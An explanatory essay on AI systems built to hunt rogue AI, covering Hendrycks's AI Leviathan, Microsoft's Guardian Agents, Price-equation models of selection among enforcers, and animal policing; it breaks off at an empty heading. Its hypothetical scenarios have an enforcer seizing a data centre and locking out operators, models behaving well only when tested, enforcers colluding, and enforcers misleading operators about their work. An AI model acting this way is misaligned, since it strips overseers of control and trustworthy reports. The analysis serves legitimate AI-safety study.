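# Value drift and power accumulation among AI systems that police rogue AI

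## What AI enforcers are and why they might become a threat

An AI enforcer is an AI system that humans have authorised to detect, contain or destroy other AI systems operating outside human control. An AI system is software, so one that escaped its operators could copy itself onto other computers, and each copy could do the same. A rogue lineage is a line of systems that descend from one another by copying or modification and that run and spread without authorisation. If its copies find new machines in minutes while human investigators need days to trace one of them, the investigators will fall further and further behind. An obvious response is to give the job to trusted software that works at the same speed. An enforcer population consists of all the enforcers running at one time, together with their copies, variants and successors.

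Policy researchers already rehearse responses to rogue AI. In the exercise behind *Infinite Potential*, run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played a senior committee of the US National Security Council and advised the president on a global cyberattack. After about a week of game time, RAND told them that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. The delay reflects how long the designers thought a government might plausibly go without knowing what it was fighting, and is not a result of the exercise.

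In November 2025, Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined the technical means of stopping a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. He thinks shutting down parts of the internet might hamper it, but would badly disrupt services that societies depend on and would probably not work fully because the network is so redundant and widely distributed. A specialised "hunter/killer AI" would be more targeted, but Vermeer calls it speculative, considers its effect on a sophisticated opponent uncertain, and lists loss of control among the new risks it could create. The fear of losing control of such a hunter predates the proposal to use an AI for the role.

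### From active shields to an AI Leviathan

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, described a version of the problem in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He discussed self-replicating molecular machines, such as artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones and destroy the biosphere within days. He proposed "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere and attack dangerous replicators, whether they had escaped from a laboratory or been released maliciously.

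Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, attacked the proposal in an essay for Wired (2000). He wrote that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous because nothing could stop it from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". Even if shields against robotics and genetic engineering could be built in time, he thought, the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He also quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who guessed that a total defence against missiles might become possible in a century or so, but that the work would also produce weapons that made missiles look primitive. Joy proposed giving up certain lines of research altogether.

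Joy raises two separate worries about a shield. The first is that it might attack healthy tissue, which in the AI case means treating a harmless system or person as a rogue one. The second is that it might rest on a technology more destructive than the threat, which would make it a hazard even if its aim were perfect. He gives no mechanism for either, and his "nothing could prevent it" is far stronger than anything he shows. Nobody has had the chance to check, since molecular assemblers did not arrive within the twenty years he thought likely. Still, a defence that can destroy replicators wherever they appear can also destroy other things wherever they appear, and this part of the objection holds for software too.

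Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, called for "AI Guardians", systems that would check whether other AI systems had strayed from their programmers' guidelines and bring them back. They called one type an "enforcer", though its powers were mild. If hackers repeatedly broke into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer would warn the contractor. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer would alert the contractor's clients or suspend the contractor's clearance. Etzioni and Etzioni also asked who would guard the guardians, and answered that humans should have the ultimate say and that every such system should have an off switch.

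That answer is hard to reconcile with their reason for wanting guardians. They argue that learning systems keep changing after release, and that no human can follow the changes, let alone in real time. If the guardian also learns, the people holding its off switch cannot follow its changes either, and will not know when to use it. A possible reply is their point that a guardian need not be smarter than the system it guards, just as a household circuit breaker is no more sophisticated than the wiring. This works where a simple device can do the guarding, but an enforcer that has to track an adaptive, deceptive opponent across many networks is unlikely to be simple.

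Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He called it an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective that holds the monopoly on legitimate violence. The scheme borrows the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among capuchin monkeys, as among many social animals, the strongest male dominates, eating first and choosing his mates. Humans often avoid this arrangement because weaker individuals band together against a would-be tyrant, and because weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one. Similarly, in Hendrycks's scheme, many cooperating AI systems with different goals, assisted by humans, would stop any single system that tried to seize too much control. He argues that rules and incentives may help to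 prevent a malicious AI from emerging, but that a Leviathan is the best protection against one that already exists.

The scheme depends on a condition about relative strength: no member may be stronger than the rest combined. If *p<sub>i</sub>* stands for the power of member *i*, the strongest member must satisfy

*p*<sub>max</sub> ≤ (sum of all the other *p<sub>i</sub>*),

which amounts to holding no more than half of the total. A group whose largest member has 40 per cent passes. One whose largest member has 55 per cent fails, however well the others cooperate, and Hendrycks says that a Leviathan in that position would be useless. He expects trouble well before that point, because power and resources tend to pile up at the top, and a Leviathan loses effectiveness as they do. His illustration is wealth: eight billionaires own as much as the poorer half of humanity.

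Hendrycks does not say how to measure power, so nobody can check whether the condition holds. Computing capacity is one possible measure, but it would understate the power of an enforcer that has few machines and holds the passwords to a power grid. The balance of power can also shift as enforcers do their work. An enforcer that keeps the machines of every rogue system it defeats becomes more powerful relative to the others with each success, so a group that meets the condition when humans set it up can later violate it.

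Coalitions are a further difficulty. If ten members each hold a tenth of the power, none outweighs the rest, but any six together outweigh the other four. The worst form of this danger is collusion against humans, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. AI systems could collude through the same channels that let them cooperate against a defector. He concludes that the Leviathan must not be fully independent of people and that the two sides need something like a symbiosis, but he concedes that humans have little to offer an advanced AI. Corals and their algae sustain an unequal exchange, in which the algae hand over as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they make in return for shelter and raw compounds, but each partner supplies something the other needs. Engineers could design AI systems so that their propagation depends on human wellbeing. Hendrycks considers this an artificial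 constraint that is useful mainly in the short term, because AI systems might eventually evolve ways around it.

He also grants that a Leviathan replaces the risk of one dominant agent with systemic risks, which are failures caused by how the members interact. These can occur even when the members mean well. Elsewhere he gives the example of the Cold War, when nobody wanted a nuclear war but both superpowers kept their weapons on hair-trigger alert. He concludes only that it is "plausible" that a group of AI systems with differing goals would be less risky than a single powerful one.

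The argument doesn't seem to support much more than that. It is an analogy with human groups, without a model or an experiment behind it, and Hendrycks names a point where the analogy may fail. Weapons let weaker people threaten stronger ones because human bodies are fragile. If AI systems turn out to have few vulnerabilities, weaker systems may have no equivalent weapon against stronger ones.

### Guardian agents in 2026

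The enforcers that companies can buy are much more modest in scope. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (July 2026) introduced Project Perception, a system of cooperating security agents. Red agents simulate attacks on a customer's systems, blue agents detect and rank threats, and green agents make repairs. Another agent routes work between them, and consequential actions need a human's approval, according to Futurum's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*.

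In October Microsoft extended the system with Guardian Agents, which watch a customer's other AI agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* describes the surrounding controls. One limits each agent to the access its current task requires, and another estimates how risky the agent's behaviour has become. As the estimate rises, the system can cut the agent's permissions, block particular operations or ask a human to decide. In extreme cases it can stop and isolate the agent. Microsoft is also extending its discovery tools to 35 more types of agent that run on users' own machines, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and its sensors look for unregistered agents.

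Guardian Agents work inside a single organisation, which owns or rents the machines, has agreed to the monitoring, and can switch it off. They do not chase self-replicating programs across the internet, which would require acting on computers whose owners had not agreed to it. They are therefore weak evidence of how enforcers with that reach would behave. The accounts of them so far also describe only a design and report no test results.

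Microsoft classes AI agents as "a new kind of insider", because they act across a company's systems at machine speed and can make mistakes or be manipulated. A Guardian Agent fits that description at least as well as the agents it watches. Nadim Abdo, the Microsoft vice-president who announced the product, accepts that no model should be its own security authority and that the controls on a model must sit where it cannot tamper with them. Those controls are meant to be deterministic, meaning fixed rules that always give the same response to the same input. It is unclear whether such rules will stay adequate as the guardian's powers grow. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) noted that the wider authority of Microsoft's security agents raises immediate questions about permissions, accuracy, oversight and auditability.

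### Four reasons to seize the same data centre

"The guardians become the threat" can refer to value drift, power accumulation or both. An enforcer's mandate is the set of targets and actions that humans have authorised. Power accumulation is growth in enforcers' computing resources, access, permissions or control over decisions beyond what humans granted. Value drift is a change over time, from any cause, in what a population of enforcers aims at or permits itself to do. Either can occur without the other. Enforcers might become more timid and give up power, or they might gather power while their aims stay the same.

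Suppose a rogue lineage has copied itself onto forty of the ten thousand servers in a commercial data centre. The enforcer began with a mandate to isolate any server on which it had confirmed a rogue copy, and to ask a human official before going further. Instead, it takes administrative control of the whole data centre, locks out the operators and keeps the servers.

The enforcer may have had bad values from the start. In that case, its training produced a system that wanted computing capacity for its own purposes and behaved well in testing so that it would be deployed. Hendrycks compares this possibility to Volkswagen's cars, which ran clean during emissions tests and polluted on the road. The rogue copies gave the enforcer a pretext and a moment when it wasn't being watched closely. Its values did not drift, so investigators who compared it with the version its developers approved would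 find no difference.

Selection, a change in a population's make-up because some variants are kept or copied more than others, could also have caused this. Say the operators began with a hundred enforcers, ten of which loosely interpreted their duty to ask an official. The loose ones cleared infections faster, so the operators made two copies of each loose enforcer for every one they made of each strict enforcer. After four rounds, 64 per cent of the population is loose, although no individual enforcer has changed how it interprets the duty, and one of the loose enforcers has now reached the data centre. Hendrycks illustrates the general point with an agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", which has more options than an agent that never breaks the law and will tend to outperform it. How far this applies to enforcers that do not copy themselves depends on conditions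 that the example assumes.

The enforcer may instead have changed through experience or contact with other AI systems. It started with sound values and did not compete with other variants. For months it isolated single servers, but the infection kept returning from neighboring machines. In the notes it keeps between cases, it wrote that half-measures fail and officials answer too late. It may also have read messages that the rogue systems left for it, or adopted other enforcers' working habits. By the night in question, it sees the operators as part of the problem. Hendrycks describes a related case in which an adaptive agent with only slight selfish tendencies gains power and then finds that selfishness helps it reach its other goals.

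The last explanation requires no change in the enforcer. Its goal is still to stop the lineage from spreading, and it is as careful as before, but officials have expanded its mandate. After one outbreak they let it isolate whole network segments, after another they dropped the requirement to ask first, and after a third they authorised action against any "facility at risk". Hendrycks expects this pattern in ordinary business, where people remove oversight for the sake of efficiency after months or years without a needed correction. The seizure is power accumulation in the strict sense only if the enforcer read that phrase more broadly than the officials meant it. If they meant it to cover entire buildings, humans granted every step. The operators locked out of their building would have trouble telling which meaning the officials intended.

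The distinction matters most for how humans respond. Restoring the enforcer from an early stored copy would erase anything it had learned on the job, but would also restore any flaw that was there from the beginning. It would interrupt selection only until operators resumed copying the fastest enforcers, and it would leave a mandate that had grown too broad unchanged. The explanations can also combine, as they do in Hendrycks's adaptive agent, where a small initial fault grows with use. The log of the seizure might look much the same in every case.

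## Whether enforcers that do not reproduce can evolve

Many plausible enforcers would never copy themselves. For example, a government might run one approved model on ten thousand machines, forbid it to create successors, and retire it after a year. Whether selection can still act on such a population depends on how later enforcers get their traits.

The usual test for evolution by natural selection is a set of three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin named in 1970. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must survive or reproduce more than others (unequal success). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions can be met regardless of where the variation comes from or who does the selecting. For example, dogs meet all three when a farmer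 breeds only the calmest ones.

An enforcer that cannot copy itself still has offspring, in the sense that matters for evolution, if its operators copy it. The biologist Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that outside structures can impose heritable differences in reproductive success, and that AI devices reproduce as soon as someone transfers the algorithms of old devices to new ones.

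### The Price equation

The Price equation divides the change in a trait's frequency into a part that comes from unequal copying and a part that comes from offspring differing from their parents. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies it to populations of AI agents. Call an enforcer expansive if it reads its mandate broadly and restrained if it reads it narrowly. Cadotte's version can then be written as

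*q*′ − *q* = Cov(*w*, *r*) / *w*<sub>mean</sub> + (E[*r*] − *q*),

where

- *q* is the share of expansive enforcers now, and *q*′ their share in the next round;
- *w* is the expected number of successors that an enforcer of a given type leaves, and *w*<sub>mean</sub> is the average of *w* over the population;
- *r* is the fraction of a type's successors that are expansive, and E[*r*] is the average of *r* over the present population;
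- Cov(*w*, *r*) is the covariance of *w* and *r*, which is positive when the types that leave more successors also leave a higher fraction of expansive ones.

The first term on the right is selection and the second is transmission.

Suppose that 10 per cent of enforcers are expansive, that copying is perfect, and that operators make 1.2 copies of each expansive enforcer for every copy of a restrained one. Then *w*<sub>mean</sub> is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. With two types, the covariance is the product of their two shares and their differences in *w* and *r*, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.018. Dividing this by *w*<sub>mean</sub> gives 0.0176. The transmission term is zero, because E[*r*] equals *q* when every successor matches its parent. The expansive share therefore rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent.

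Each further round multiplies the ratio of expansive to restrained enforcers by 1.2. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so after *n* rounds it is 1.2<sup>*n*</sup>/9. The expansive share is 49.8 per cent after twelve rounds and 54.3 per cent after thirteen, and it passes 90 per cent in round 25. With a smaller advantage of 1.02 copies instead of 1.2, the expansive enforcers need 111 rounds to become a majority. That takes over a century if operators adjust the population once a year, but less than five days if software adjusts it every hour.

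This matters for safety testing because Cadotte shows that selection can push a population past a certified limit even when every member behaves exactly as it did when it passed the test. Suppose expansive enforcers exceed their mandate in 5 per cent of cases and restrained ones in 1 per cent, and officials will tolerate an average of 2 per cent. The starting population averages 1.4 per cent, stays within the limit for six rounds and exceeds it in the seventh.

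The calculation leaves out chance. In a small population, random differences in which enforcers get copied can eliminate the expansive type early or let it take over. In such cases, Cadotte recommends calculating how likely each type is to take over and weighting the long-run harm by that probability. The advantage of 1.2 is also an invented figure, and nobody has measured such an advantage for real enforcers.

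### How later enforcers get their traits

The government's ten thousand copies of one model are the easiest case. The model is frozen, so its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, don't change after release. The inheritance route is the file of weights, which is identical for every copy, so *r* is identical too. A quantity that doesn't vary cannot covary with anything, so the selection term is exactly zero. The copies may still act differently, because they meet different cases and because language models usually choose their output partly at random. One might seize a data centre while another isolates a single server. If the operators are pleased with the seizure and make a thousand copies of the enforcer responsible, the new copies will have the same weights as all the others.

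This result is secure but narrower than it seems. Cadotte points out that a successor can inherit code, instructions and working state as well as weights. If one agency instructs its enforcers to "isolate confirmed infections" and another to "protect the network", the two populations differ even though their weights are identical. If the second agency then clears more machines and other agencies adopt its instructions, there is variation, unequal success, and inheritance through the instructions. Freezing the weights therefore rules out selection only if the operators also freeze everything else that affects how the enforcers behave.

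Retraining on logs is a less obvious route. Suppose the operators delete all their enforcers at the end of each year and train a new model on the records of that year's successful operations. No enforcer has a descendant in the ordinary sense. But suppose also that 10 per cent of operations are expansive, and that these succeed 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for restrained ones. Expansive operations then make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45), or 11.8 per cent, of the successes in the log. If the new model imitates the log faithfully, it will act expansively in 11.8 per cent of its operations, and the expansive share of the next log will be higher still. The Price equation describes this process, with operations in place of enforcers and training data as the means of inheritance. A real training run might exaggerate or dampen the habits in its data, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

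Some biologists would object that this isn't natural selection, because it lacks parents and offspring. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, argue that natural selection requires only that a population have what they call memory. By this they mean some stability over time in its mix of variants, whatever the source. They built a simulation with two types of unit that cannot reproduce. The surroundings generate the units at random, and each unit alters its surroundings so that they become more likely to generate its own type. At regular intervals the program destroys every unit, leaving only the altered surroundings. The type that alters its surroundings more strongly can still become more common. They had the chemistry of early life in mind, and their model introduces no new variants, so it cannot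 show how strong the effect would be in AI. But it does show that deleting every enforcer between rounds does not by itself stop selection, if the next generation learns from what the last one left behind.

Human reviewers can cancel the advantage exactly by reading the log before training and removing one in six of the successful expansive operations, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If they remove more, the expansive share shrinks. Removing enough is easy if expansive conduct is easy to recognise, but hard if the log records only that the infection is gone.

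Enforcers that keep notes and share tools can evolve without retraining. A new enforcer that reads its predecessors' notes can acquire their habits, even if those predecessors are no longer running. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators check any deployment of agents for five properties: creation of new instances; persistence of things such as prompts, memories and tools; ways of varying them; pressures that favour some variants; and access to an environment such as a cloud service. They cite Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Their paper is a letter and reports no experiment, but it gives a concrete account of how agents could inherit traits.

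Boudry and Friederich think sharing of this kind weakens natural selection, because when improvements pass between lineages, it matters less which lineage survives. This is true of selection among enforcers. If they all read the same notebook, they will differ little, so copying one more often than another will change little. But enforcers may reuse some notes more often than others. One note on recurring infections might contain advice to ask an official for wider authority, and another might contain advice to take over the neighbouring machines first. If enforcers reuse the second note 1.2 times as often as the first, its share will grow along the same curve as before. To detect this, an auditor would have to count notes, which would be impossible without the lineage records of prompts, memory states and tool libraries that Rana and Singh want developers to keep.

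The remaining case is an enforcer that modifies its successors. It can pass on weights, code and instructions together and change any of them on purpose, so the transmission term matters. Suppose the expansive share still starts at 10 per cent, every enforcer leaves the same number of successors, and 2 per cent of the successors of restrained enforcers come out expansive. Selection is zero because *w* doesn't vary, but transmission alone raises the expansive share to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, which is again 11.8 per cent. Officials who counted expansive enforcers before and after one round could not tell this from selection with a 1.2 advantage. The remedies differ, though, because equalising the number of copies would stop growth from selection but not growth from transmission. If both processes operate, the share reaches 13.5 per cent.

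A population that creates successors can also produce unauthorised ones. In a model by Cadotte, an authorised population grows by a constant factor each round and occasionally produces an unauthorised agent, while monitoring keeps each unauthorised line shrinking. For example, 1,000 enforcers might grow by 10 per cent a round, with one in a hundred producing an unauthorised successor each round and each unauthorised agent leaving half a successor on average. Every unauthorised line dies out, but new ones keep appearing. Unauthorised agents settle at about 1.7 per cent of the authorised population, so their number grows as that population does. An evaluator who followed only one line would miss this growth and report that containment was working.

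### What families of models inherit

Existing models provide some evidence on inheritance. Developers often fine-tune a published model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, and other developers then fine-tune the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs these family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One family begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. People made all of these copies, and they copied some models much more than others. The original has eighteen children, only two of which had children of their own.

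Laufer and his co-authors treated the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task, as a kind of DNA, and measured how much the labels of any two models overlapped. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also tend to be more alike than parent and child. If changes were small and random, the opposite would hold, because a child is one step from its parent and two from its sibling, so the siblings must be changing in the same direction. Licences moved from restrictive commercial terms towards more open ones, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms. Models also went from supporting many languages to supporting only English, and their documentation became shorter.

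The drift in licences may be a precedent for how enforcers lose their restrictions. A licence is a restriction that the maker of the parent model attaches, and developers further down the line dropped it often enough to produce a trend. Ten agencies that adapted the same enforcer to the same kind of work might likewise all loosen the same restriction without consulting one another. In the terms of the Price equation, much of the drift in licences looks like transmission, since the developers changed the trait as they made the copy, though the figures cannot rule out that selection contributed. The analogy is limited because a licence label is text attached to a model, and the study did not measure whether a cautious model has cautious descendants.

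### Breeders and ecosystems

Human choice among versions counts as selection if the versions differ and pass on their differences, but it is less clear what traits such selection produces. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among AI developers meets Lewontin's conditions and will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions are met but reject the conclusion that selfishness will follow. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that AI evolves, then predicts selfishness from the results of blind selection, in which no intelligent agent does the choosing. Many breeds of dog also meet Lewontin's conditions, and centuries of selection have made them meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard current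 AI is domesticated, since developers decide which models to build and release.

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Enforcers that officials test, approve and copy fit the breeder scenario, while a rogue lineage that spreads across the internet fits the ecosystem scenario.

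The researchers are much less reassured by the presence of a breeder, however. Farmers selected for traits like milk yield, which had no effect on their ability to control the cow. Developers select for intelligence, which is the advantage that lets humans stay in control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The researchers also doubt that there is a single breeder. A company may select for docility, while platforms that use its models select for engagement and attackers select for skill at attacking.

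Boudry replied in PNAS in July with "Domesticated, not feral", a condensed version of a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he answers that greater ability need not bring a wish to escape control. Chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster and are as easy to switch off as ever. He thinks the many selectors resemble the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops, each with different tastes. Selection in many directions should make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

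Neither reply applies well to enforcers. A chess program can only choose moves, so making it stronger gives it no new way to resist its owner. An enforcer's job is to break into machines and defeat software that resists removal, and getting better at this would also make it better able to resist its owner. This doesn't show that it would want to, and Boudry may well be right on that point. The argument from diverse tastes is weaker here because buyers of enforcers mostly share the same goal of getting rid of rogue systems quickly.

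*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If an enforcer does something disastrous once in 100,000 operations, a test of 1,000 operations has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but ten thousand copies that each perform ten operations a day will do it about once a day. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that dog breeders always worked this way and knew nothing of genetics. That is true, but a vicious streak missed in one dog makes only that dog dangerous, whereas a flaw missed in an enforcer is present in every copy.

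Müller and his co-authors also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine. They concede that this copying is not yet a product of evolution. The experiments are relevant to whether AI could become feral, but not to what happens to AI that remains under human control. Müller and his co-authors also appeal to the "converging intuition" of several experts and to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. It also seems to offer no clear guidance on enforcers, because either deploying them or not having them could conceivably lead to catastrophe.

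The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he expects that some will eventually get loose, by accident or malice. He expects a long arms race with no final winner, as with computer viruses, in which people will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones". His optimism therefore depends on having these enforcers and on their staying domesticated while they hunt.

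Boudry and Friederich themselves give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that selects the most lethal weapons completely controls their reproduction, and some owners have bred dogs for viciousness and then suffered for it. Enforcers are more like these dogs than like spaniels. The best fit may be what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. In the data-centre example, the operators wanted speed but also got looseness.

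### Selection for usefulness and selection in training

The most common reason for optimism is that people keep AI systems that serve them well. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve humans even slightly better to multiply and take over the gene pool. Boudry adds that deception harms a model's prospects, because developers retrain models that show signs of it, and he cites an argument that competition has made successive models better aligned. This pressure is real, but it acts on faults that somebody notices. Until someone complains, an enforcer that expands its role may look more useful than a restrained one.

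The arithmetic above requires only that broad readings of the mandate score better on whatever measure the operators use, and that nobody corrects for this. The enforcer does not have to deceive its operators. Boudry and Friederich discuss an agent that does, hiding its selfishness from the people who select it, and reply that this story presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For the story to be Darwinian, they argue, AI systems would have to grow slightly more selfish over many generations without provoking their designers into selecting against it. The charge of circularity seems fair, but it does not apply to the arithmetic, which requires no hidden motive.

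Selection may also begin before there is a population of enforcers. The "behavioral selection model", proposed in 2025 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, treats training as selection among motives. Training strengthens whatever in a model produced well-scored behaviour and weakens the rest. In Lewontin's terms, the variants are the tendencies that might guide the model's actions, success is the score, and inheritance occurs because each update to the weights starts from the last. Suppose developers train an enforcer to stop simulated outbreaks. It might act well because it aims to stop outbreaks within its mandate, because it aims for a high score, or because it aims to hold more machines and stopping outbreaks gets it more. If all three motives lead to the same actions during training, they receive the same score, so the score cannot be used to separate them.

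Boudry would object to the word "motive". He argues that today's language models have no drives of their own, and that what looks like deception is imitation of the human text they learned from. He says a model gains nothing by deceiving people, since doing so doesn't affect whether it propagates. He also quotes Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems struggling to survive. But training can still select for tendencies, because they reside in the parameters. And Boudry's point about propagation doesn't hold for an enforcer whose logs train the next one. If the enforcer misleads its operators about how it cleared a network and the log records the operation as a success, the habit reaches its successor. Later logs don't change a frozen model, but it keeps whatever tendencies its training had already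 favoured.

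## How policing evolves in animal groups and when the police cheat

Nobody can yet observe whether the AI hunters that Boudry wants would stay docile, but biologists can observe policing in many animal groups. In biology, policing is behaviour by which some members of a group suppress selfish reproduction or competition by others. It evolved without a designer or supervisor, and in some species the animals that police others break the rule they enforce.

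### Why honeybee workers eat each other's eggs

A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers often eat these eggs. The biologist Francis Ratnieks explained in 1988 how eating the eggs could benefit those workers, and *The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) credits him with coining the term "policing". His explanation is based on how closely a worker is related to different males. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) restates the arithmetic.

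Pick a gene at random from a male bee and ask how likely a given worker is to carry a copy of it through shared descent. The answer depends on who laid the egg:

- If she laid it herself, the probability is 1, because a male has no father and gets all his genes from his mother.
- If the queen laid it, the probability is 1/2, because the worker inherited half of the queen's genes.
- If another worker laid it, the gene is equally likely to have come from that worker's mother or her father. The mother is the queen, so in that case the probability is again 1/2. If the gene came from the father, the first worker carries it only if she has the same father. This has probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the effective number of males that the queen mated with. The total is 1/4 + 1/(2*n*).

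A worker therefore gains by replacing another worker's egg with one of the queen's if 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) is less than 1/2, which requires *n* to be greater than 2. The figure for another worker's son is 0.75 with one mate and 0.30 with ten. *Does Patriline Composition Change over a Honey Bee Queen's Lifetime?* gives estimates for honeybees of 5 to more than 20 matings, depending on the species, which is well above the threshold.

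By the same figures, every worker has a reason to cheat, since her own son scores 1 and the queen's son only 1/2. In rare "anarchistic" lineages of honeybee, workers lay eggs while the queen is present and mark them with chemicals like hers. This presumably helps the eggs escape the police, according to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*.

Relatedness does not fully explain why workers police each other. Workers that reproduce may also impose a cost on the colony, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes research that attributes much of policing to this cost. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that *Camponotus floridanus* workers eat other workers' eggs only once the colony has grown large, although relatedness stays the same throughout. This behaviour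 may not be policing. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that the workers may just be following a rule to destroy unfamiliar eggs, since they seem very unlikely to lay eggs while a fertile queen is present. Policing can also fail where relatedness favours it. In one colony of red honey ants whose queen had an effective 3.5 mates, workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* suggests that workers may escape notice in the nest's many small rooms.

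### The cost of policing and the cost of competition

Honeybee policing shifts reproduction from workers to the queen, and the colony need not become more productive as a result. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, considered groups whose members damage a shared resource by competing for it, as herders do when they overgraze a common pasture. Each individual competes with intensity *z* and puts effort *a* into policing the others. If competing has no direct cost, the individual's reproductive success is

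*w* = (1 − *ca*) × [*a*<sub>mean</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>mean</sub>)*z*/*z*<sub>mean</sub>] × [1 − (1 − *a*<sub>mean</sub>)*z*<sub>mean</sub>],

where *c* is the cost of policing and the means are averages over the group. The first factor is the vigour the individual has left after paying for its policing. The second is its share of the resource: policing ensures that members divide part of it equally, and they get the rest in proportion to how hard they compete. The third is how productive the group remains after the damage from competition.

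Without policing, competition settles at 1 − *r*, where *r* is an individual's average relatedness to its group, and success settles at *r*. If *r* is 0.2, members compete at 0.8 and achieve a fifth of what a peaceful group would. Now suppose a mutation adds a small amount of policing, ε. An individual that carries it loses *c*ε × *r*. Its relatives may carry it too, so the group's average policing rises by *r*ε, which saves *r*ε × (1 − *r*) of the group's output. The gain exceeds the loss if

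*r* < 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.6, for example, policing can spread among half-siblings (*r* = 0.25) but not among full siblings (*r* = 0.5). Close relatives already restrain themselves, so police have less damage to prevent.

Brandvain and Wade separated selection within groups from selection among them. Suppose everyone competes at a level of 0.8 and policing lowers an individual's score by 20%. If half the group polices fully and half does not, police score 0.48 and civilians score 0.6, because civilians benefit from policing without doing any. In a group with no police, everyone scores 0.2. Police therefore do worse than civilians in their own group, but their groups do better than groups without police. Brandvain and Wade found that police and free-riding civilians can coexist stably. They also found that relatedness strengthens selection among groups for policing if the level of competition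 is held fixed. Policing nevertheless reaches higher levels in groups of distant relatives, because competition there is much fiercer.

When policing is nearly complete, the animals it restrains also evolve a stronger tendency to compete, which reaches (1 − *r*)/[*r*(1 − *c*)]. For half-siblings with *c* at 0.2, that is 3.75, five times the level without policing. Brandvain and Wade quote Frank's comparison with a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. A group that has evolved under strong policing could likewise suffer badly if the police disappeared.

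In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) looked for similar patterns in the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which have independent police systems under one federal code of law. In place of genetic relatedness, he used a similarity score that was higher for cantons with fewer inhabitants and a smaller proportion of foreigners. In 2009, cantons with higher scores had less crime per head after he controlled for police spending (a correlation of −0.81), and they spent less per head on police (−0.54). Within any one year, however, cantons with more policing had more crime, probably because cantons with more crime spend more on police. Only the changes between 2005 and 2007 fitted the prediction that policing reduces crime (−0.44).

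Differences between cities and rural areas could produce much of this pattern even if kinship had no effect. Populous cantons score low on similarity by construction, and they may have more crime for other reasons. Uri, one of the smallest cantons, had the lowest proportion of foreigners and about a third as many recorded crimes per head as Zürich, but it spent nearly as much per head on police (about 606 francs, against Zürich's 630). Kümmerli's data also cover only what the cantons spent on police, not how honestly the police behaved.

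### Separating reproductive cells from body cells

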